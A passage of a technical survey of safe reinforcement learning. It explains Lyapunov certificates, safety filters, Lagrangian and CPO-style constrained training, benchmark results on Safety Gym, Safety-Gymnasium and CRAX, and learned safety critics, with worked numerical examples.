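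Hyperlyve instead relies on the structure of networks with ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat boundaries and is linear within each one. Checking the corners of a region is enough to show that v is positive throughout it. The slope of v is constant within each region, so the physics is the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. In a two-dimensional example, a candidate with eight neurons divided the space into 16 regions, and Hyperlyve found violations in ten of them. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that the checking problem is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can check every such network efficiently unless P = NP.

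Formal verification tools still handle only small systems. *SCORE* (2026) compares methods under a limit of ten minutes per certificate. Two combinations of a neural network and a logic-based solver managed at most two state dimensions, and a third managed ten, the most that passed a formal check. SCORE's own method reached 500 dimensions by using random search and extreme value statistics, but this gives statistical confidence and does not prove the condition at every state. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) trains a Lyapunov function for a ten-dimensional system but supports it only with numerical tests, and describes formal verification in high dimensions as still challenging for the leading tools.

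These proofs also need an accurate description of how the system moves. The Lyapunov benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) replaces the physics of a quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate it. A proof about that network applies to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the network's output and the quadrotor's actual motion.

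Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow for such a difference. The designer supplies the main dynamics and a limit on the size of the disturbance in each state, and v must fall even when the disturbance pushes in the worst direction. Very close to the goal, the disturbance may outweigh the controller, so the proof shows only that the machine ends up near the goal. They tested this on six simulated systems, including a robot arm and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They assume that the limit on the disturbance is already known, but in principle a GP's confidence interval could supply it, which would let a verifier replace Berkenkamp's grid.

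### Filters that override an action

A Lyapunov function proves that the machine returns to one goal state, but many tasks require only that it never fail. A safety filter checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces it if a fallback controller could not recover afterwards. The agent can then learn with any standard algorithm.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a perfect filter. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if every possible next state lies in Ω, and otherwise replaces it with an action that has this property. If every training episode starts in Ω, the agent never fails, whatever actions it proposes. This guarantee has no failure probability δ because the filter considers every possible next state, however unlikely.

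The theorem also shows that the filter does not prevent the agent from eventually learning the best safe policy. The agent can treat the filter as part of its environment, which is then an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges here too. Every filtered policy is safe, so none can get more reward than the best safe policy. The filter leaves that policy unchanged, so the agent can still find it.

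The filter is difficult to build because the standard exact method, dynamic programming, does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues. They instead used a simulator to train two neural networks, a fallback policy and an estimator of whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them. One filter relies on the estimate. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car reaches a safe stop within a fixed number of steps. A stopped car stays safe, so a successful simulation proves that recovery is possible even though nobody has verified the fallback policy.

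They tested both filters in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a car with more than 40 sensor readings. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The agent committed no violations with the simulating filter in five training runs per task, each lasting 100,000 or 150,000 steps. It committed some with the filter that relied on the network's estimate, but fewer than an unfiltered agent or one trained under a cost limit. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the others. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest, probably because it spent less time driving into the wall.

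The figure of zero covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback had already learned by trial and error in the simulator, where crashes do no damage. The test environment was also a simulation, so the filter's forecasts were not tested against the differences between a simulator and a real car. The simulating filter also isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it rejects safe actions from which this fallback can't stop in time. The proof of safety still applies, but the proof that filtering doesn't reduce task performance does not strictly cover this filter.

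A filter can also slow learning, even if it doesn't change the best result. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the largest safe torque is 0.3, proposals of 0.5 and 5 both become 0.3 and get the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that 0.5 was the better proposal. Markgraf and colleagues found this more harmful when the filter was the last layer of the policy network than when it was part of the environment, because in the network the training signal in that direction vanishes. Penalising the agent in proportion to each correction restores the signal, and with suitable remedies a filter in the network can match or outperform one in the environment.

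### A learned fallback with a small certified base

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines a small Lyapunov certificate with a filter. The paper's method, PS2-RL, starts with a small base set around a resting state. A simple linear controller provably keeps the machine inside this set. PS2-RL then trains a neural-network fallback in simulation to reach the base set quickly. The reward for arriving shrinks with every step, and the fallback gets no reward if it breaks a safety rule on the way.

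A state counts as recoverable if the fallback, simulated from that state, reaches the base set within a fixed time without breaking a rule. At every step, the filter calculates how a small change in the current action would affect this simulated recovery. It then picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps recovery possible. The fallback network needs no certificate. If it is bad at recovering, fewer states count as recoverable, which restricts the agent more, but the guarantee still holds.

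PS2-RL can handle more dimensions than a grid-based method because it checks only the recovery from its current state, whereas Berkenkamp's algorithm certifies a whole region in advance. Yun and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to simulate a recovery grows with the cube of the number of state dimensions, while the size of a grid grows exponentially.

Their largest test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables for position, velocity and orientation. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, but it was not allowed above 3 metres, so perfect tracking would have broken the height limit. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes.

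| Method | Safe episodes | Worst violation (metres) | Typical position error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 100% | 0 | 0.59 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 0 | 1.34 |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 0 | 1.99 |
| Control barrier filter | 100% | 0 | 3.71 |
| Penalty in the reward, high | 99.9% | 0.004 | 1.14 |
| Penalty in the reward, low | 47.3% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
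| Cost limit, Lagrangian training | 58.6% | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| Cost limit, CPO | 70.0% | 2.41 | 10.62 |

Model predictive shielding simulates a fallback. A control barrier filter uses a formula to limit how fast the machine may approach the edge of a safe set. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains a network under a cost limit.

PS2-RL with the learned fallback tracked the loop better than any other method, including those that exceeded the ceiling. The learned fallback could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, so it left the agent more room near the ceiling. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from a trained policy, no episode was safe. Adding it only after training made every episode safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse than when the agent had trained with it.

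Yun and colleagues report that their method, PS2-RL, was again safe in every episode of a simpler lane-keeping task with three state variables, while model predictive shielding was safe in 97.8%. But their proof also has conditions on timing. A digital controller acts only at intervals, so it must act often enough that safety at those moments implies safety in between.

PS2-RL needs an exact, deterministic model of the machine's motion, either as equations in which the control input enters linearly or, in a proposed extension, as a differentiable simulator. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. An agent with such a model still has to learn how to do its task well, while Berkenkamp's agent also has to learn how the machine moves.

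### How far exploration can expand the region

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how large a region an agent can safely explore when the dynamics are unknown. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and this set must contain the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state obeys the constraint and every possible next state also belongs to the zone. An agent that stays in the zone always has a safe action available.

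The algorithm alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current model and refining that model. To refine it, the agent tries every state-action pair in the zone and replaces each pair's set of possible next states with the one it observed. The algorithm then uses a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics to narrow the possibilities outside the zone. It deletes any possible next state that is farther than the constant allows from every possible next state of some other pair. With fewer possibilities left, the next zone may be larger. The process ends when neither the zone nor the model changes, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium.

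They prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never gets less certain. They also prove that a zone can't grow unless data from inside it rule out possibilities outside it, so some continuity assumption is unavoidable. Finding every possibility that the Lipschitz constant excludes is NP-hard, so their program compares pairs two at a time. This may leave some impossible states in the model, which makes the agent more cautious but no less safe.

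The designer must supply a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and a starting model that contains the true dynamics and is accurate enough somewhere for the first zone not to be empty. The motion must be deterministic. The agent violated no constraints in experiments on three simulated tasks with two or three state variables. In a pendulum task with the default settings, the final zone covered only 52% of the largest zone possible under the true dynamics.

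In the simplest task, an object moves along a line and the agent controls its acceleration. The agent explored 100% of the largest possible zone with the true Lipschitz constant, 1.73, and with 1.90, but only 1.08% with 2.0. The drop is probably so sharp because the states lie on a grid of whole numbers, where no two are between 1.42 and 1.99 apart. Raising the constant from 1.73 to 1.90 therefore admits no additional next states one step from a measurement, while raising it to 2.0 admits four more.

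Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of the constant and lowering it until exploration succeeds, but never below the true value. Exploration can also succeed when the estimate is too low, but the guarantee no longer holds, so the user can't tell from progress alone when to stop lowering it.

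## Deep agents trained under a cost limit

In the SCORE comparison, formal certificates handled at most ten state dimensions, but deep constrained agents can handle far larger problems. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which such agents learned to move a simulated humanoid forward under a speed limit, using 376 measurements at every step. The designer only has to write a cost function and choose a limit d, but there is no proof that the agent will stay within the limit while it learns.

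### Putting a price on cost

Most deep constrained agents use Lagrangian training, which replaces the constrained problem with a single score:

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, interprets it as a learned price of breaking the constraint. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, adjusts the network to raise the score, and then updates the price:

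λ ← max(0, λ + α (measured cost − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the limit is 25, the measured cost is 60 and α is 0.01. The multiplier then rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35 per update. Suppose also that driving through hazards earns so much reward that the agent stops only when the multiplier reaches 3.5. Starting from zero, this takes ten updates. With 20 episodes per update, the agent runs 200 episodes at a cost of 60 each, for a total of 12,000, compared with 5,000 if each episode had stayed at the limit.

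The delay also makes the agent too cautious later. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost has fallen to the limit of 25, so it is highest just as the agent reaches the limit, and the agent keeps getting more cautious. If its cost drops to 5, the multiplier falls by only 0.2 per update, and the agent gives up reward until the multiplier is low enough for the reward from entering hazards to outweigh the penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle of too little penalty followed by too much. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the swings towards caution larger.

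Starting with a high multiplier on cost doesn't solve the problem either. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 on two tasks with a simple point-shaped robot. The robot met the limit, but its reward could drop substantially. They also trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. Under Lagrangian training, it roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. A multiplier that is high enough for a robot that can barely walk may be too low for one that can run, and it rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit.

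Control engineers would call the standard update integral control, because λ depends on the accumulated error. PID Lagrangian methods add a term proportional to the current error and another for how fast it is changing. With a proportional gain of 0.1, a cost of 60 immediately adds 3.5 to λ, and this term returns to zero once the cost is back at 25. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and treats the classic and PID updates as special cases. The paper tests this controller only in simulation, where it reduced oscillation.

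A single Lagrange multiplier applies equally in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, which suits state-wise constraints better. However, the network tends to oscillate more, and because it generalises between neighbouring states, it can wrongly penalise safe areas close to a hazard. The paper proposes a way to stabilise the training.

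All of these changes make training approach the limit more smoothly, but *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that the policies produced during training are safe.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the cost limit. Running a new policy to measure its cost could exceed that limit, so their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates the cost from data that the old policy collected.

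The estimate uses the cost advantage A(s, a). This is the extra future cost that the agent should expect if it takes action a once in state s and then goes back to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The new policy's cost is approximately

C(π_old) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from the old policy, the actions come from the new one, and γ is the discount factor. The approximation gets worse as the new policy leads the agent to different states. CPO therefore searches only a trust region, which contains the policies whose average difference from the old one is at most δ. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities.) Among the policies in this region with an estimated cost of at most d, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

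Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after such an update satisfies

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. If ε is 1, there is a state in which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost by 1.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. The theorem therefore allows a cost about 14 times the maximum possible. Reducing the second term to 1 with the same ε would require a δ of about five billionths, and each update would then hardly change the policy.

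An ε of 1 may be pessimistic, because ε approaches zero as the new policy approaches the old one. With a limit of 25 and the same δ and γ, the bound rules something out only when ε is below about 0.05. However, ε depends on the worst state, and the trust region limits only the average change across states, so the policy can still change a lot in a state the agent rarely visits.

Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first policy is within it and the expectations are exact. They don't use it because its steps may be very small when γ is close to 1. Their claim that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training therefore fits the stricter update better than it fits the algorithm they ran.

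The implementation makes further approximations. It replaces the reward and cost with linear functions of the network's weights, and the divergence with a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy the limit, it takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. As a safety margin, it can also add to the cost a learned probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

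CPO worked better than its bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with up to 102 state dimensions and compared it with Lagrangian training that used the same kind of trust-region step. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian agents often overcorrected or undercorrected. In most comparisons the measured cost included the safety margin, so the true cost was lower. CPO also avoided having to choose a fixed penalty. In the four-legged robot task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very large violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to collect any reward.

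### A budget for every state

In 2018, Chow and colleagues proposed another way to keep each update within the limit. Their method uses a Lyapunov function to bound expected cost, whereas Berkenkamp uses one to show that a machine returns to its goal. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) explains Chow's method and builds on it.

The method starts from a policy that already meets the limit and divides its unused budget among the steps. Suppose the limit is 25, the current policy's expected cost is 15 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The new policy may choose an action only if it raises the expected future cost by at most (1 − 0.99) × (25 − 15) = 0.1 compared with the current policy's action. Even if the new policy uses this allowance at every step, the discounted increases add up to at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so its expected cost is at most 15 + 10 = 25.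 This guarantee doesn't require the two policies to be similar, and its bound doesn't include the slack of 1,400.

It does need the correct future cost of every action in every state. A neural network estimates these costs from the states that the agent has visited, and its estimates can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. Sikchi and colleagues therefore add a trust region and a penalty that grows without limit as an action's estimated extra cost approaches the allowance, so the policy stays some distance below it. They call the resulting method LBPO.

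### Why training breaks the limit

An agent has to incur costs to learn what causes them, because its network has no information that a hazard is dangerous before the agent's first contact with one. Tomilin and colleagues give this as the reason that every method they measured noticeably exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. A safety critic, a network that predicts which actions are dangerous, also needs examples of danger to learn from.

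The measurements are also noisy. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 9. A policy with a true average cost of 30 would then appear to meet a limit of 25 in about 29% of batches. In those batches the multiplier would fall when it should rise, and CPO would not correct the policy.

Even a perfect estimate would leave the problem that the limit applies to an average. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of an expensive episode instead. If the total cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ is below a threshold ρ, Chebyshev's inequality gives

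P(total cost ≥ ρ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ρ − μ)²).

To keep the probability of reaching 100 below 5%, the mean has to be at least 4.4 standard deviations below 100, which is at most 56 when σ = 10. The rule is cautious, since a mean of 84 would be enough if the costs followed a normal distribution. This caution lets the agent learn from the spread of its costs before any episode reaches the threshold.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on a walking robot with a limited battery and on a grid of snow and ice. They report no constraint violations during training in feasible environments. But the constraint permits a small share of high-cost episodes, and their worst-case bound contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)² as CPO's.

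### What a limit of 25 permits

The usual cost limit in these benchmarks is 25 per episode. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, an agent can be in unsafe states for up to 2.5% of the episode and still meet the limit. That may be reasonable for tyre wear, but if the unsafe steps are collisions with people, a robot can hit someone in every episode and still count as safe.

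In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive cost limit confuses the problem's definition with an algorithm setting. They tested this by running existing methods with a limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the agents used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

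A cumulative budget suits fuel, or total exposure to something harmful. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) argues that it suits operating limits badly, because a robot can't save up unused torque and use it later. In the paper's method, each violation reduces how much all later rewards count. If every violation multiplies later rewards by 0.9, rewards that come after ten violations count for about 35% of their original value. The method helped a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles learn a realistic walk, but it gives no guarantee about individual actions. It also doesn't limit total cost in general, since the paper constructs a small MDP in which its measure of survival stays fixed while the total cost grows without bound.

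### Measurements on Safety Gym and its successor

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which Ray and colleagues described in their paper on benchmarking, was the first widely used set of tasks for deep constrained agents. OpenAI built it to measure progress towards agents that respect constraints during training. Sikchi and colleagues used 12 of its tasks, in which a robot must reach a series of goals, or push a box to them, without touching hazards. The robots are a simple point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo, with between 60 and 104 sensor readings.

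They trained each method for 20 million steps and counted how many of the policies used during training broke the cost limit. The table averages the results over the four tasks for each robot. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm with no constraint, and PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO.

| Method | Unsafe policies: Point | Car | Doggo | Final reward as a share of PPO's: Point | Car | Doggo |
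|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 54% | 56% | 54% | 39% | 4% |
| CPO | 59% | 51% | 0% | 26% | 16% | under 1% |
| Chow's Lyapunov method | 56% | 43% | 0% | 31% | 28% | under 1% |
| LBPO | 10% | 2% | 0% | 39% | 38% | under 1% |

CPO and Chow's method are supposed to keep every policy within the limit, yet about half of their policies for the point and the car exceeded it. The zeros for Doggo are weak evidence of safety because those agents earned almost no reward. Sikchi and colleagues found that CPO and Chow's method relied mostly on recovering from violations after they happened. The original code for Chow's method was unavailable, so they wrote their own version, which may differ from the original.

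LBPO did much better, but it needs a safe policy to start from. Sikchi and colleagues obtained one by first training the agent to minimise cost. On one of the point robot's tasks, this training produced no safe policy, and 34% of LBPO's policies broke the limit. An agent on a real machine would need a safe starting policy from another source, such as a simple hand-designed controller.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to more robots and tasks and compared 16 algorithms. Its main results are for the policies at the end of training. With a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on 6 of 20 navigation tasks and CPO on 12. Both did much better on six tasks where the robot only had to obey a speed limit, with PPO-Lagrangian exceeding the cost limit on one and CPO on none. The speed limit is the same everywhere, whereas the navigation tasks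 involve much more randomness.

Ji and colleagues also found that costs during training oscillated around the limit for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more time far above and far below it. A PID controller reduced the time far above the limit at a similar reward. The *Case Study* from OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, shows the same pattern on four tasks. Over 10 million training steps, PPO-Lagrangian had large swings in cost, and the PID version had much smaller extremes.

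### Overshoot during training in CRAX

Most benchmark comparisons have used the reward and cost of the final policy, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). Two agents can finish with the same cost after very different numbers of accidents. CRAX therefore also measures overshoot, the average amount by which an agent's cost exceeds the limit during training, divided by the limit. With a limit of 25, a score of 0.5 means the excess averaged 12.5 over all of training. Once the policy's average cost has crossed the limit, episodes below the limit don't cancel those above it.

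Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods and PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and they repeated it with ten random seeds. They measured overshoot for four of the methods at the easiest level:

- PPO-Lagrangian, with the standard multiplier.
- PPO-PID, with a PID controller for the multiplier.
- P3O, which raises a penalty for as long as the agent breaks the limit.
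- FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same problem as CPO at each update and then fits the network to the solution.

On the humanoid speed-limit task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. P3O's overshoot was greater than 1, which means its average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS stayed within the limit but hardly learned to move, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. The constraint mattered, since unconstrained PPO finished with a cost of 1,153.

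All four methods also overshot noticeably when the point robot had to push a block and when it had to circle inside a boundary. None ever exceeded the limit in two other tasks, but unconstrained PPO finished within the limit on both, so those tasks are a weak test of safety. P3O learned faster than the Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks and overshot the most on seven. PPO-PID overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either broke the limit.

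The methods controlled final costs much better. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS on two navigation tasks, the final cost stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. PPO-Lagrangian was also the only method to finish within the limit on every task at the two harder levels, but it earned less reward as a result. At the hardest level of a task in which the point robot visits goals, it earned 7, while P3O earned 56 and also met the limit. On a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with four of its feet off the ground, PPO-Lagrangian earned zero reward.

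An agent can have an overshoot score of zero and still act unsafely. With episodes of 1,000 steps, 500 million steps make 500,000 episodes. An agent whose average cost was exactly 25 per episode throughout would score zero but accumulate a total cost of 12.5 million.

Tomilin and colleagues gave four methods camera images of 64 by 64 pixels instead of sensor readings. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods, including unconstrained PPO, learned a useful policy. On the other three, the constrained agents earned less reward and met the cost limit less reliably than they did with sensor readings.

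### Aiming for zero cost

A cost limit of zero is the natural choice when a single violation is unacceptable. Wagner and colleagues show that this limit causes trouble for the standard methods, because cost is never negative and so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. The agent behaves unsafely for a long time if the multiplier starts too low, and stays overcautious once it gets too high.

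CPO has a different problem. As long as the agent's cost is above zero and no policy in the trust region brings it to zero, CPO takes recovery steps that ignore reward. For example, a rover's best rock might lie at the end of a narrow but passable ledge. While the rover still makes mistakes on the ledge, the fastest way to reduce cost is to stop going there, so it may never learn to cross safely. Wagner and colleagues construct a small MDP in which CPO gets stuck this way.

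The SB-TRPO algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. It uses the remaining freedom to improve reward, so the rover can practise its steps on the ledge instead of just avoiding it. An idealised version provably converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the best reward at that cost, in any finite MDP.

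They compared it with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation near the end of training, and the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

| Task | Safe episodes: SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Reward: SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
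| Car, circle | 99% | 99% | 86% | 7.5 | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| Point, push | 79% | 77% | 59% | 0.33 | −1.2 | −0.29 |
| Car, push | 71% | 93% | 65% | 0.38 | −1.3 | −0.13 |
| Point, goal | 68% | 86% | 47% | 1.6 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| Car, goal | 66% | 82% | 45% | 1.4 | −0.73 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 100% | 58% | 860 | 880 | 510 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 99% | 57% | 48 | −3.8 | 18 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of the three methods with a positive reward on every task. CPO was safer on the two goal tasks, but its negative rewards show that the robot avoided hazards without doing the task. None of the methods was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. Even after training for zero cost, the SB-TRPO car touched a hazard in about a third of its episodes on the goal task. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect every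 method, and recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use.

Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also improve safety step by step instead of forcing each policy into the safe set. They first compute an improved policy guaranteed to be closer to the set, without restricting it to what a network can represent, and then train a network to imitate it. They prove that this kind of process converges to the safe set, and report that it makes training more stable early on, when the agent doesn't yet know where the boundaries are. SafeMPO's results match or exceed those of carefully tuned constrained methods. But the proof doesn't rule out violations during training, because a policy that is getting closer to the safe set may still be outside it.

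### Does it matter if training happens in a simulator?

A common reply is that violations during training do no harm because the robot that crashes is simulated. Wagner and colleagues state this assumption and leave safe exploration out of scope. The methods in this section are also hardly practical without a simulator. One CRAX run of 500 million steps with a two-jointed arm takes 13 minutes on a single graphics processor. At 0.02 seconds per step, a real arm would have to move continuously for about 116 days to complete as many steps.

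The reply works if the simulator includes the hazards the real machine will meet, the final policy is safe enough, and the agent stops learning before deployment. The results on zero cost show that the second condition can fail even in the simulator. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer well to complex real applications.

Results can differ even between two simulators. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian on the same task, an ant-shaped robot with a speed limit, in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. Final rewards and costs were similar, but the agent learned about twice as fast in CRAX and overshot the limit less. The cause is unclear because the simulators handle contact between objects differently and the two versions of the algorithm also differ. Overshoot measured in a simulator therefore doesn't reliably predict how many accidents the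 same method would cause on a real robot.

Learning the task freely in a simulator and adding the constraint later isn't always safe either. Tomilin and colleagues first trained agents without a constraint at the hardest level, then switched to a constrained method for the second half of the training steps. When the arm had to reach targets without touching hazards, every method except FOCOPS finished above the cost limit.

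In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected the reply to weaken over time because some parts of the world, such as interactions between people and AI systems, are hard to simulate, which would move training into the real world. An accurate simulator also gives less reason to accept violations in the finished policy, because methods such as PS2-RL can use it to check each action before the machine takes it. Without one, the agent has to learn about some hazards by encountering them.

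## Learned predictors that block dangerous actions

An agent can learn to predict hazards from the ones it has already encountered. The methods in this section train a neural network to make these predictions, then change or block an action if the predicted danger is too high. Unlike PS2-RL, they need no exact model of the machine, but their check is only as reliable as the network's predictions. Four papers from 2018 to 2021 introduced designs that recent methods still resemble.

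### A layer that corrects the action

The simplest design looks one step ahead. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, consider machines with a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as the temperature in a data centre. Let c be its current value, which plays the role of the cost. A network takes the state s and outputs a vector g(s), which estimates how strongly each component of the action a changes the cost:

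next cost ≈ c + g(s) · a

The network can depend on the state in a complicated way, but the prediction is linear in the action. The closest action with an acceptable prediction therefore has a simple formula:

λ = max(0, (g · a + c − C) / (g · g)), corrected action = a − λg

Suppose g = (2, 0), the policy proposes a = (1, 0.5), the current cost is 0.3 and the limit is 1. The predicted next cost is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, which is 1.3 over the limit. Dividing 1.3 by g · g = 4 gives λ = 0.325, so the corrected action is (1 − 0.65, 0.5) = (0.35, 0.5). Its predicted cost is exactly 1. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the predicted cost.

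Dalal and colleagues prove that this formula solves the correction problem if some action satisfies the predicted limits and at most one limit at a time forces a change. They prove nothing about the network's error. If the true g were (3, 0), the corrected action would lead to a cost of 1.35. There may also be no available action that satisfies the limits. With a current cost of 3.5, the first component would have to be −1.25, which is impossible if the motors accept only values from −1 to 1. A machine with inertia can reach such a state through steps that each looked acceptable, so Dalal and colleagues start correcting early. In one task, where a ball had to stay between 0 and 1 on each axis, they set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9.

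The network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. An agent with the safety layer then trained on four simulated tasks, ten times each, and had no violations in the evaluation episodes, which alternated with training episodes. This count excludes the initial random episodes, which ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary. Agents that received a penalty near the boundary instead of the safety layer ended a significant share of their episodes in a violation at all six penalty margins tested. The tasks were easy to make safe because the only hazards were the edges of a simple region.

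### Critics that overestimate danger

A safety critic predicts further ahead. It is a network Q(s, a) that estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains such a critic to overestimate this probability. The critic learns from a signal that indicates only whether the agent has failed. Training also raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore gets a higher estimate than it would from fitting the data alone.

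Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it if Q(s, a) is at most (1 − γ)(χ − F). Here γ is the discount factor, χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode, and F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If F exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it. The agent draws up to 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest Q(s, a).

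Their main theorem bounds the failure probability of each new policy, with high probability, by

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε/(1 − γ)².

ζ is the sampling error in F, and the last term is the same slack as in CPO's bound. Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the danger of the policy's actions, relative to the previous policy's. If Δ is large enough, it cancels the slack. But with the values used earlier for CPO (δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1), Δ would have to be about 14, and errors in differences between probabilities can't exceed 2. Even with ε = 0.05, Δ would have to be 0.7, and such a critic would reject almost everything. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a very large Δ would stop the agent from acting at all.

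Δ is also an average over the states the agent visits, so a critic can overestimate danger on most of the map, underestimate it at the crater's edge, and still have a positive Δ.

In tests on simulated navigation, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, including CPO and a version of Leave no Trace. Failures still occurred when χ was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training, when they concede the guarantee doesn't hold. They add that avoiding all failures is impossible without earlier data.

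### A second policy for recovery

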